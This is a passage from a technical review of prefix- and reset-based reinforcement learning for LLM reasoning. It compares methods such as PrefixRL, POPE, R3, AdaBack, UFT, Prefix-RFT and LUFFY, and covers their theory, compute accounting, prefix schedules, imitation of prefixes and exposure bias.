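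The result can fail if no policy in the class can solve every problem. Suppose a small model can learn only one of two policies. The first always succeeds with a prefix and never without one, while the second succeeds half the time in both cases. If training uses each original problem plus three prefixed versions of it, the first policy scores 3 per problem and the second scores 2. The first therefore maximizes the objective, even though it is useless without prefixes.

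Theorem 3.3 is the bound from the earlier comparison with DR-PO. Its first term is the square root of $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi^0)/T$, where $\mu$ is the policy that generated the stored solutions, $\pi^0$ is the starting model and $T$ is the number of rounds. Its second term is the critic's error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ rollouts per round. Besides the assumptions of Theorem 3.2, the theorem assumes that the set of candidate critics $\mathcal{F}$ contains the exact value function of every policy and that $\pi^0$ gives each stored solution a nonzero probability. The theorem covers natural policy gradient with resets to every position in the stored solutions, whereas the experiments use REINFORCE with three fixed cut points.

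The published proof appears to be missing a factor of the horizon $H$. The performance difference lemma sums a policy's shortfall over all positions, but the proof averages it. In the 20-press lock, a policy that presses at random falls short by almost 1, while the average over positions is 0.05. Restoring the sum puts a factor of $H$ inside the first square root and multiplies the second term by $H$. The bound remains polynomial, but for 10,000-token solutions it requires 10,000 times as many rounds and 100 million times as many rollouts per round as the published version.

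Proposition 3.4 states that in the worst case, PrefixRL outperforms the same algorithm without prefixes by at least $1 - TNe^{-H}$ when the total number of attempts $TN$ is much smaller than $e^H$. The proof uses a combination lock with two buttons, so its bound has powers of 2 instead of $e$. PrefixRL receives the correct sequence as its stored solution.

### Who pays for the search?

PrefixRL is given the answer in the lock example, but the model had to find the answers itself in the main experiment. The theorem is misleading about how much compute finding them takes.

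Setlur and colleagues note that if finding a correct solution takes $R$ attempts, the KL term in the bound is only about $\log R$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 attempts and 13.8 for a million. The first term of the bound is therefore only 1.4 times as large for a million attempts as for 1,000, but the search still takes a thousand times as many attempts.

The figure of $\log R$ also applies to a different policy from the one in the theorem. It is the divergence of the starting model's entire distribution of correct solutions from the starting model. The theorem assumes a policy that always writes the one stored solution, so the divergence depends on how unlikely that exact text is. If the starting model gives each token a probability of 80%, the divergence for a 10,000-token solution is about 2,200. Using $\log R$ would require resets to many different correct solutions of each problem, and each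 takes about $R$ attempts to find.

The experiments do count the compute used in the search. Setlur and colleagues estimate that sampling a token takes two arithmetic operations per model parameter and that training on it takes another six, so an attempt that is only sampled uses a quarter as much compute as one the model also trains on. If each of the 1,000 problems took 1,000 attempts, the search would use as much compute as 250,000 training attempts of the same length. An ordinary run of 400 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each, has 409,600 training attempts. Leaving out the search could therefore have changed the comparison substantially.

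PrefixRL can still outperform ordinary reinforcement learning because it reuses correct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning also occasionally finds a correct answer to a very hard problem, but it discards the answer after one update. PrefixRL starts many later attempts from prefixes of that answer. This reuse explains a twofold saving better than the exponential gap in Proposition 3.4 does, because the model still has to find the first correct answer by ordinary sampling.

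Searching for correct solutions takes no extra compute if earlier training runs have already produced them, and using a stronger model can reduce the compute needed. Prefixes from Qwen3-4B-instruct worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own and took less sampling to collect. Llama's prefixes took more sampling to collect and helped Qwen less.

A model that never solves a problem cannot supply its own prefix, so the solution has to come from a person or another model. Even then, Qu and colleagues expect prefixes to fail when the model lacks the knowledge to continue them.

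### Later tests

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) independently tests PrefixRL against GRPO at equal training compute. It used Qwen3-1.7B and about 6,800 hard problems from the DeepMath dataset, with prefixes from solutions by the much stronger model DeepSeek-R1. On 1,000 other problems of the same difficulty, accuracy without a prefix was 36.2% after PrefixRL and 30.1% after GRPO, averaged over three runs. Doubling the number of attempts per problem in GRPO, within the same compute budget, raised its accuracy to only 31.7%.

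This is a real but much smaller advantage than Setlur and colleagues found. The budget was also small, allowing GRPO only one pass over the data. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has only an 8% chance of getting at least one correct answer in its eight attempts.

Beliaev's method adjusts the prefix length during training to keep the success rate near 50%. It reached 48.2% and solved about 17% of the training problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. Those failures are weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, because a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 16 attempts 72% of the time. The advantage over GRPO shrank from 22 percentage points at 0.6 billion parameters to 9 at 4 billion, which may be because larger models can already solve more of these problems before training. If so, harder problems could restore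 the advantage.

In *MOER* (2026), attempts that began with an expert's prefix stayed more accurate than unaided ones throughout training, though the gap narrowed. Some of this narrowing was inevitable because the method shortens its prefixes during training.

Software engineering studies use the largest models and provide the main tests outside mathematics, but they address a slightly different question. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) returns a coding agent to points in its own earlier attempts and has it try a different action from there. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 41.7% of tasks, compared with 36.7% after GRPO with the same training time. The method requires restoring the agent's files and programs reliably and with little overhead.

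Zhu and colleagues trained coding agents with up to 32 billion parameters. If only one or two of eight attempts at a task succeed, their method restarts from part of a successful one. If six or seven succeed, it restarts from part of a failed one to make the task harder. The 14-billion-parameter model reached the baseline's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 173 hours instead of 268.

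We can learn little about unsolvable problems from these savings, because the method discards any task on which all eight attempts fail. The speed-up may not come mainly from helping with hard tasks. In a mathematics experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, the full method reached the baseline's training score in 1.92 times fewer steps, but a version that only used successful prefixes on hard problems reached it in 1.13 times fewer.

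## How long should the prefix be, and should it shrink during training?

If a prefix stops one line before the answer, the model will almost always finish correctly and learn very little. It also practises in a state that it may never reach from the prompt. If the prefix contains only the first line of the solution, the model may still have almost no chance of solving the problem. GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong.

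The useful range of prefix lengths can be narrow because, as Setlur and colleagues found, accuracy jumps suddenly once a prefix includes a decisive step. A prefix that ends just before that step is nearly useless, and one that ends much later includes steps the model could have learned to do itself.

PrefixRL cuts a solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of the way through, regardless of where the decisive step is. If that step comes at 60%, all three prefixes end before it 12.5% of the time. The figure rises to 42% if the step comes at 70%, and to 100% if it comes at 85%.

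POPE uses the shortest of several evenly spaced prefixes from which the starting model succeeds at least once. If no prefix works, Qu and colleagues use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. However, one success doesn't show that the model will succeed often from that prefix. If it succeeds 5% of the time, only about a third of groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer.

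Both rules choose the prefixes before training and never change them. The alternative is to move the starting point as the model improves.

### Growing outwards from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, did this for simulated robots, without any demonstrations. One task was to fit a ring over a peg, and another was to insert a key into a lock and turn it. The method needs only one example of the finished state:

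1. Reset to the finished state and take short runs of random actions, which scatter the robot over nearby states.
2. Train from 200 of these new states, mixed with 100 starting states from earlier rounds so that the robot does not forget them.
3. Keep the states from which it now succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time.
4. Take random actions from those states to find new ones, and repeat.

When training started from states spread over the whole area, the robot succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only when the task was almost complete at the start. The reverse curriculum taught it to succeed from many distant states. Without the selection in step 3, learning was slower but still better than with ordinary training.

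The random walk has no counterpart in text. A robot arm can undo most of its movements, so random actions can lead from the goal back towards ordinary starting positions. A language model only appends tokens, and appending random tokens to a correct answer does not lead back to the question. Language-model versions of the method therefore need a complete solution to delete tokens from.

### Sliding the start backwards

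Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, cut each correct solution at five or six points, at line breaks where possible. They tested staged training, in which the model practises from the last cut first, then from earlier ones, and finally from the bare prompt. Their final method, R3, is named for this reverse curriculum but instead mixes all the starting points throughout training.

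The R3 experiments used PPO to train Llama2-7B after SFT, on eight tasks in mathematics, logic, reading and inference. The reported average accuracy was 61.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning, 62.8% for staged training and 65.6% for R3, although the eight R3 scores average 65.9%. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, R3 beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 3.2 to 5.8 points across three models that solved the problems by writing programs.

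Sliding the start backwards thus gave about a third of the improvement that mixing gave. Accuracy in staged training dropped sharply whenever the starting point moved, which Xi and colleagues attribute to the model overfitting to the simple patterns of the early stages. They also removed one group of starting points at a time from R3, and found that removing those nearest the prompt did the most harm and removing those nearest the answer did little. Giving a larger reward for success from harder starting points lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 50.5% to between 41.9% and 44.1%.

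The 20-press combination lock shows how much a good schedule could add. It takes about 40 attempts if the start moves back at exactly the right moments, and about a million without resets. If every attempt starts at a random position, only one in 20 starts at the press the learner needs to learn next, so the total is at most about 800. Resets therefore remove the exponential growth in attempts with the lock's length, and the schedule reduces attempts by at most a further factor of about the number of starting points. With the five or six starting points in R3, that reduction is modest, and a poor schedule can easily lose it.

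### A separate prefix length for each problem

A single schedule for the whole dataset also ignores how much problems differ. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, adjust the prefix separately for each problem. Their method, AdaBack, keeps an interval from $\rho_{\min}$ to $\rho_{\max}$ for the share of the solution to reveal. At each visit it draws a share $\rho$ from the interval, samples a group of attempts, and compares their average reward with a threshold of 0.5:

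- If the average is below 0.5, $\rho_{\min}$ becomes $\rho$.
- Otherwise, $\rho_{\max}$ becomes $\rho$ and $\rho_{\min}$ returns to 0.

Suppose the first draw reveals 70% of a solution and five of eight attempts succeed. The next draw falls between 0% and 70%. If it is 30% and every attempt fails, the following draw falls between 30% and 70%. This is a randomized binary search for the shortest prefix that still works. As written, the rule never raises $\rho_{\max}$, so after one lucky group, a problem's prefixes can stay too short for the rest of training. In 10% of draws, AdaBack ignores the interval and uses the prompt alone, because training converged more slowly without these attempts.

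The best evidence for AdaBack comes from an artificial task. The input is 16 random bits. For each one, the model writes a free bit, which can take either value, and then a check bit. The check bit must be 1 if the input bit, the free bit and the previous check bit include an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A completely correct answer earns a reward of 1, and an incorrect answer with the right number of bits earns 0.1. A model that knows only the format gets all 16 check bits right once in 65,536 attempts on average.

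With 1,024 examples and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT followed by ordinary reinforcement learning never got past a reward of 0.1. AdaBack solved the task in under 700 iterations. R3, with a starting point at every gap between bits, had reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations, over 20 times as many. That is roughly the slowdown you would expect from the lock example when mixing about 32 starting points.

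This task also shows how resets can teach something that copying examples does not. To learn from the examples alone, the model has to discover which three of the many earlier bits determine each check bit, and each example shows only one ending for its prefix. With a reset, the model samples several endings from the same prefix. When it flips the free bit, the correct check bit flips too, and the model can learn this link by comparing the rewards. Amani and colleagues support this explanation with known bounds on learning such functions, but the bounds omit constants, so the evidence that SFT fails at this size is experimental.

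On real mathematics problems, AdaBack's advantage over R3 was small and inconsistent. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, AdaBack scored 73.3% to R3's 74.2% on GSM8K, 19.1% to 19.2% on the harder MATH problems, and 10.6% to 9.6% on DeepScaleR, the hardest of the three. Amani and colleagues point out that the solutions to these problems have only a few steps. When they joined pairs of GSM8K problems to make longer ones, AdaBack scored 49.2%, compared with 42.7% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. AdaBack gave no benefit when ordinary reinforcement learning quickly solved nearly all the training problems.

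### A smooth schedule and its theorem

*UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) returns to one schedule for all problems but makes it gradual. The average share of the solution revealed falls along a cosine curve from 95% to 5% over the first 300 of 500 training steps, then stays at zero. Each prefix has up to five segments of the solution, and the number varies randomly around the current average, so the mix of prefix lengths never changes abruptly. Halfway down the curve, for example, one attempt in 32 has no prefix and one in 32 has all five segments. Like MIXER, UFT also trains the model to imitate the revealed part.

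Liu and colleagues claim that UFT escapes an exponential cost. They consider a tree with $B$ choices at each of $H$ steps. In the worst case, any reinforcement learning method that has no solution to draw on needs at least $B^H/4$ attempts to reach a 50% success rate. They prove that UFT needs on the order of

$$\frac{B H^5 (\log B)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

attempts, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between a correct answer and the best wrong one. With the constants included, and a policy that starts out guessing at random, this comes to about $3 \times 10^{12}$ attempts for the 20-press lock, far more than blind search. At 100 presses it is $2 \times 10^{15}$, against about $10^{30}$ for blind search.

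The theorem does not support the shrinking schedule, because the algorithm in its proof draws prefix lengths uniformly throughout training. Liu and colleagues note that any distribution that includes every length would also work. The proof also gives the policy separate parameters for every state, so nothing it learns in one state carries over to another. UFT also receives a correct solution, which the methods covered by the lower bound do not. In this tree, copying that solution would work without any exploration.

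The experiments were mixed. Liu and colleagues trained five models on an arithmetic puzzle, competition mathematics and logic puzzles, and tested them on nine benchmarks. Average accuracies were:

| Model | Ordinary RL | R3 | UFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.3% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.1% | 18.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2% | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
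| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% | 5.0% | 3.7% |

Prefixes helped the models that learned little without them, but the largest Qwen model, which learned well from the prompt alone, did best with no prefixes.

UFT's lead over R3 on four of the models could come from the schedule or from the imitation. When Liu and colleagues used the schedule alone, it still beat R3 but did worse than SFT followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. A shrinking prefix therefore did better than a fixed mixture, the opposite of what Xi and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that Xi and colleagues' staged version moved every starting point at once and abandoned the old ones, while the cosine schedule changes the mixture gradually.

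### Do long-reasoning models need a curriculum?

Qu and colleagues argue that the prefix does not need to shrink during training if the model has been trained to reason at length. Such a model checks its work, restates earlier steps and sometimes starts again. Even with a fixed prefix, it often returns to ideas from near the beginning of the solution, so it gets practice close to the prompt. Qu and colleagues contrast this with the models that Amani and colleagues used, which write short answers and so need the prefix length adjusted.

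They tested this by telling the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the prefix. It then did better on problems with a prefix and worse on the same problems without one. This is good evidence that going back over the prefix helps the skill carry over. But the experiment varied the instruction, not the prefix length, so it doesn't show whether a fixed prefix works better than a shrinking one. Half of POPE's hard problems have no prefix, so the model practises beginnings even if it doesn't backtrack.

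Beliaev argues that a fixed prefix becomes less useful as the model improves. The learning signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate from the prefix, and this product falls from 0.25 to 0.09 when $p$ rises from 50% to 90%. Beliaev's method therefore measures the success rate over the whole batch every few steps and lengthens or shortens all the prefixes to bring it back to 50%. It also adjusts for difficulty, giving up to 15 percentage points more of the solution than the common setting on harder problems and up to 15 points less on easier ones. In the last fifth of training, the method gradually lowers a cap on prefix length to zero.

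All problems share one prefix-length setting because each problem comes up only about once in 100 steps, too rarely to track its success rate from a few attempts. Amani and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in AdaBack on large datasets, where most problems have to rely on the average prefix length of the others. With a shared setting, however, a batch average of 50% may mean that the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, in which case it learns nothing. The 15-point adjustments reduce this risk, but if accuracy on a problem jumps from near zero to near one at a decisive step, no prefix length will produce a 50% success rate.

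Beliaev's adaptive method was more accurate than training with fixed prefixes when both used the same training compute and were tested without prefixes. The models were small and continued long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, so an adaptive prefix can help with long reasoning even if it isn't necessary. Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Beliaev's advantage over GRPO was smaller for larger models, and Qu and colleagues used a model as large as the largest Qwen3 model Beliaev tested. Running POPE with fixed and with shrinking prefixes at equal compute would directly test the claim by Qu and colleagues.

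### Adapting the hint

Other work uses simpler rules. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) trains for one epoch without help. In each of the next $N$ epochs, it reveals another $1/N$ of a problem's solution if the model still fails, or hides $1/N$ if it succeeds. If $N = 4$ and the decisive step comes 60% of the way through the solution, the model would see 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the solution in the first four epochs. If it succeeds at 75%, the fifth and last epoch still shows 50%. Training on that problem would then end with half the solution showing, so a rule this gradual needs many epochs to get back to the bare prompt.

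*Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) applies prefixes to product recommendation. It picks the shortest prefix from which the model can reach the reward after SFT, then keeps that length fixed, much as POPE does. By the end of training, only about 12% of groups in one setting and 17% in another gave no learning signal.

A hint can also vary in what it reveals. *Off-Context GRPO* compares solution prefixes, in steps of 20%, with five levels of written hints. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of finding the number bases $b$ in which 17 divides 97. The mildest hint is to write both numbers in terms of $b$. The most detailed one gives them as $b+7$ and $9b+7$ and explains how to eliminate $b$. Unlike a prefix, the mild hint can point to the decisive step without supplying everything before it.

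A hint that makes success likely may still teach the model only to use hints. *Teach to Learn* (2026) found that hints raised scores a lot during training but only slightly in testing. To fix this, it adjusts how much the hinted attempts count. The same model also learns to write the hints, and the method removes the part of the hint-writing update that works against solving the problems. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a separate hint writer. The writer gets a higher reward when a hint leads to a mix of right and wrong answers, and when the right answers would still be likely without the hint. The second condition penalizes hints that give the solution away, which a rule based only on the success rate cannot do.

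## Should the model also be trained to imitate the prefix?

A model that has learned to finish solutions from a prefix must still write the beginning itself when it isn't given one. Masked methods such as DR-PO, POPE and PrefixRL never train on the prefix tokens. Blended methods also raise the probability of the prefix tokens, as MIXER did in 2015. This directly teaches the model how to start a solution, but it can replace the way the model already reasons.

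### Prefix-RFT

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, introduced a blended method called Prefix-RFT. For each problem, it samples seven attempts from the prompt and one from a prefix of a stored solution. All eight form a single group, and each attempt's advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus the group's mean. Leaving out PPO's ratio and clipping, the update follows

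$$\sum_{i=1}^{7} A_i \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}) \;+\; A_8 \Big( \sum_{t \ge L} \nabla \log \pi(y_{8,t} \mid s_{8,t}) + \sum_{t \in K} \nabla \log \pi(y_{8,t} \mid s_{8,t}) \Big)$$

where $L$ is the first position after the prefix and $K$ is a selection of the prefix tokens. A masked method would drop the last sum.

If only the prefixed attempt succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the prefix gets an advantage of 0.875. If five of the unaided attempts also succeed, its advantage is 0.25, and if all eight attempts succeed, it is zero. The model therefore learns to imitate the prefix most strongly on the problems where it does worst without help. If the prefixed attempt fails and others succeed, training makes the prefix less likely, a problem that gradient masking avoids. This case was probably rare for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose success rate with a prefix came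 close to 100% within 100 steps.

The selection $K$ contains the 20% of prefix tokens with the highest entropy, where the model is least sure what comes next. Among the 20% with the lowest entropy, the model's first choice already matched the stored token 99.9% of the time, so there was little to learn. Among the selected tokens, it matched only 29.8% of the time. When Huang and colleagues raised the share to 80%, the model quickly picked up the length of the stored solutions instead of getting better at the problems. Choosing 20% at random delayed this but did not prevent it.

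The prefix also gets shorter on average during training. Its share of the solution is a random number between a lower limit and 95%, and the lower limit falls along a cosine curve from 95% to 5% over 500 steps, so the average share falls from 95% to 50%. With uniform cuts throughout, nearly every prefix would contain the first lines of a solution but few would contain the last, so the model would seldom imitate endings. Uniform cuts lowered accuracy, though the method still beat SFT alone and reinforcement learning alone.

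### LUFFY

LUFFY, the method of *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), trains the model to imitate complete solutions without ever having it continue from partway through one. It adds solutions by a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1, to the group of the model's own attempts. A correct solution earns a reward of 1, so its advantage is largest when the model's own attempts fail.

PPO and GRPO weight each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. LUFFY leaves out the division for text written by another model, partly because the two models may split text into different tokens. The weight is then the current model's probability $u$. A token with a probability of 1% would get one ninetieth of the weight of a token with a probability of 90%, so the model would learn least from the steps it is least likely to take.

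To correct this, LUFFY replaces $u$ with $u/(u+0.1)$, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, explains. Differentiating this gives each token's log-probability gradient a weight of

$$\frac{0.1\,u}{(u+0.1)^2}$$

which is 0.083 at a probability of 1% and 0.090 at 90%, so the two tokens now count almost equally.

### A faulty baseline

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Prefix-RFT had the highest average over six benchmarks, ahead of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. But Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced a fault in the SFT baseline to two bugs in widely used training software. The more serious bug affected runs that moved part of the computation off the graphics processor to save memory.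 In those runs, the software split each batch into parts but passed on the gradient from only the first. The other bug gave every part of a batch equal weight, regardless of how many tokens it contained.

The table gives the original averages and those that Limozin and colleagues measured with corrected software:

| Training | Huang and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 | 52.2 |
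| Reinforcement learning | 45.5 | – |
| Reinforcement learning with an added SFT loss | 40.1 | – |
| UFT | 44.2 | – |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | – |

Correct SFT alone matches Prefix-RFT, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards raises the score to five points above Prefix-RFT's. On Llama-3.1-8B, whose pretraining included much less mathematics, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7 on five benchmarks, while Prefix-RFT averaged 17.0. Blending did not save compute either. With reinforcement learning cut from 500 steps to 50, the two-stage method still reached 55.6 on the Qwen model, using about 55% of LUFFY's compute. Limozin and colleagues point out that a blended stage might still improve results after correct SFT, but none of the papers they checked had tried it.

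Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion with up to 889,000 stored solutions and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. The blended methods, LUFFY and Prefix-RFT, quickly reached an average of about 71.5 and then levelled off. SFT improved more slowly but reached 76.9, and reinforcement learning after SFT raised the average further. The blended methods trained on only about 37,000 problems, which gives SFT one advantage in the comparison, but Ding and colleagues chose this subset because the blended methods did worse on the full set in preliminary runs.

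### Masking and imitating the same prefix

The more serious bug did not affect Prefix-RFT itself, so its internal comparisons are still useful. They include a direct test of masking, with these averages on the same six benchmarks:

| Treatment of the prefix | Average |
|---|---|
| No prefix (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 45.5 |
| All prefix tokens masked | 45.4 |
| All prefix tokens trained | 45.7 |
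| Highest-entropy 20% trained (Prefix-RFT) | 51.8 |
| All eight attempts from one masked prefix | 33.8 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the model has to learn from the prefix tokens explicitly. However, the masked version was a weak form of resetting. It sampled only one ending per prefix and compared it with attempts from the prompt, so training never directly compared different continuations of the same prefix. PrefixRL samples eight endings from the same prefix and compares them with each other. Early in training, the prefix in the masked version also covered 95% of the solution, which left little to learn.

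The last row, which Huang and colleagues call a DR-PO variant, has the opposite problem because no attempt started from the prompt alone. If the variant used the same length schedule, the prefix averaged 72.5% of the solution over the run. DR-PO did well that way in summarization, but only after SFT, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not receive here.

Training on every prefix token gained almost nothing, so the table doesn't show that more imitation is better. By Huang and colleagues' measure, the selected 20% of tokens account for 78% of the prefix's contribution to the gradient, so it is surprising that removing the other 22% added six points. They tested significance by repeating the evaluation of finished models, not the training, so some of this gap could be variation between training runs.

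### When imitation did harm

Qu and colleagues tested human solutions as training targets on the hard problems they used for POPE. SFT on the full solutions gave a pass@1 of 2.0% on these problems, compared with 13.6% for reinforcement learning alone. It also lowered pass@1 on AIME 2025 from the starting model's 48.1% to 33.9%. A milder version, SFT on POPE's prefixes joined to correct endings sampled from the model, reached 5.1% on the hard problems. POPE, which used the same prefixes only as context, reached 15.5%.

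The paper describes both baselines as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but its discussion suggests that these scores may have been measured before the reinforcement learning. If so, the comparison with 13.6% is unfair, and SFT alone did improve on the starting model's 0.6%. But the paper also reports that reinforcement learning after this SFT solved virtually no more hard problems than reinforcement learning alone.

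Qu and colleagues report that both long and short SFT cause problems. Many passes over the solutions make the model memorize them, so its later attempts are all alike. If SFT stops early, the model can't write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions. They also tried LUFFY on the human solutions but could not get it to train stably.

Setlur and colleagues had similar trouble with the model's own solutions. After SFT on one correct solution for each of 1,000 hard problems, token entropy dropped sharply, and it fell further during reinforcement learning, to as low as 0.01. An entropy of 0.01 corresponds to choosing between two tokens with probabilities of about 99.9% and 0.1%. SFT raised pass@1, but pass@64 began to fall after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning because extra samples mostly repeated the same attempts. PrefixRL kept most of the model's entropy.

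Setlur and colleagues also tried adding the stored solution to the update whenever all of the model's own attempts failed, with importance weights to correct for the solution coming from a different source. The exact weight is the product, over all tokens in the solution, of the current model's probability for the token divided by the source's. If the current model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely than the source did, the weight is about 21,000, and if it makes each 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. Such weights make the gradient extremely noisy, so the researchers used a separate, clipped weight for each token, which reduces the noise but biases the gradient. The variance was still much higher than with PrefixRL, and the training reward eventually collapsed.

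PrefixRL also beat LUFFY by more than 10 percentage points on held-out benchmarks, even after Setlur and colleagues tuned LUFFY by trying three values of its shaping constant.

### Why the results differ

One difference is how unlikely the stored text is under the model. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a loss of about 0.67 per token on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it gave a typical token a probability of about 51%. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this to 44%, and Prefix-RFT raised it to 64%. These solutions are close enough to the model's own writing that imitation needs only moderate changes. Human solutions are probably less likely under the model, though Qu and colleagues give no comparable figure.

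In Setlur and colleagues' experiment, the model had written the solutions itself, so their likelihood cannot explain the entropy collapse. The small number of solutions is a better explanation, and the researchers expect a much larger set to reduce the problem. The experiments in which SFT did harm used a few hundred to 1,000 solutions, while those in which it did well used at least 46,000.

The style of the prefix also matters, and its effect depends on what the model can already do. Written proofs usually leave out the failed attempts and checks behind them. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model in POPE, already reasons at length, so imitating short proofs can remove useful habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with an average of only 19.0 on the six benchmarks, and training on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions gave it habits it lacked. Ding and colleagues also found that results depend on the starting model.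 UPT, which switches between SFT and reinforcement learning for each problem, did better than the other methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but worse than plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B.

Imitation can help even on problems the model finds hard. Huang and colleagues picked 256 training problems on which reinforcement learning had struggled. After SFT, the model solved 85% of them at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 14% after reinforcement learning. SFT had trained on solutions to these same problems, so some of the successes are probably memorized, but even those give later reinforcement learning a reward to learn from. Qu and colleagues likewise think training targets may be necessary where the model cannot continue even a good prefix.

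The evidence for masking the prefix is therefore strongest when there are only a few hundred or a thousand solutions and the model already reasons well in its own way. When there are tens of thousands of long solutions and the model has not yet learned to reason at length, the evidence best supports SFT on whole solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. One can also train with masked prefixes after SFT, as Setlur and colleagues did with their Llama model.

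The case for blending is strongest when stored solutions are scarce and the model is weak. With only 450 problems, Prefix-RFT brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to an average of 37.6, compared with 41.1 on the full dataset and 30.0 for reinforcement learning alone. It worked almost as well with solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model (39.8) as with those from a 32-billion-parameter one (40.6). But these experiments don't include a masked method that makes several attempts per prefix. A fair test would start from a model that has had correct SFT, sample eight endings from each prefix, and change only whether the update includes the prefix tokens.

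## Does what is learned after a given prefix carry over to text the model begins itself?

After training, a model has to write its own openings. If it has practised continuing openings by people or stronger models, it might do badly with its own weaker ones, which would be a form of exposure bias. It might also never learn to write openings that it knows how to continue successfully, which would make its new skill at endings useless.

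### How much harm does exposure bias do?

The most direct measurements of exposure bias date from 2019 to 2022 and come from models far smaller than today's. Their results conflict, partly because the tasks differ.

The harm was clearest in machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system by teacher forcing on medical texts and tested it on legal and computing texts, the Koran and film subtitles. Two native German speakers judged samples of the output and classed 33% to 35% of the translations of unfamiliar texts as hallucinations, meaning at least partly fluent English that had nothing to do with the German, compared with 1% to 2% for medical texts. For example, the system translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it".

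Wang and Sennrich compared the probability of each token in the correct translation with that of each token in a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar texts, the probabilities differed clearly only for the first few tokens. After that, the translation system relied so heavily on the preceding English that a wrong opening barely lowered the probability of the tokens that followed.

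Wang and Sennrich then continued training with a method that samples four translations of each sentence and makes those with higher BLEU scores more probable. The system therefore trains on its own text, much as in reinforcement learning. Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the system and from 33% to 26% in another, while quality on medical texts stayed the same. This is a drop of about a fifth, and some of it may be due to training on BLEU rather than to the change of context. If the pattern holds for resets, exposure bias should matter most on hard problems, where the model's own openings are also most likely to be wrong.

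Results were different for ordinary prose. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer language model on Wikipedia articles. They gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more from either the article or the model itself, and had it write another 20. If exposure bias were serious, the model should write much better after human text than after its own, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer.

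Neither happened. BLEU after human prefixes was within 0.3% of BLEU after the model's own prefixes at every length. Human raters scored the quality of the writing at 3.61 out of 5 after 60 human tokens and 3.59 after 60 model tokens. Continuations scored about 0.12 points lower on fit with the preceding text when the model had written the prefix. But a poor prefix is harder to fit no matter who continues it, and this gap did not clearly grow with length either.

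BLEU is a coarse measure, so He and colleagues ran a second test with a trained model in place of the human author, which let them compute the correct next-token probabilities after any prefix. They then trained a smaller model on the first model's text. The smaller model's predictions were 1% to 3% further from the correct probabilities after its own prefixes than after the first model's. Shuffling the words in the first model's prefixes put the predictions almost 90% further off, but this effect faded as the smaller model continued writing. The researchers call this ability self-recovery.

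However, a model can recover its style without recovering its facts. An article about a pilot can get a fact wrong and still continue in good prose, but a proof with an error in its third line usually fails unless someone notices the error. BLEU would not show whether a model had recovered its facts or only its style. He et al. also acknowledge that a model that ignored its context completely would pass their tests.

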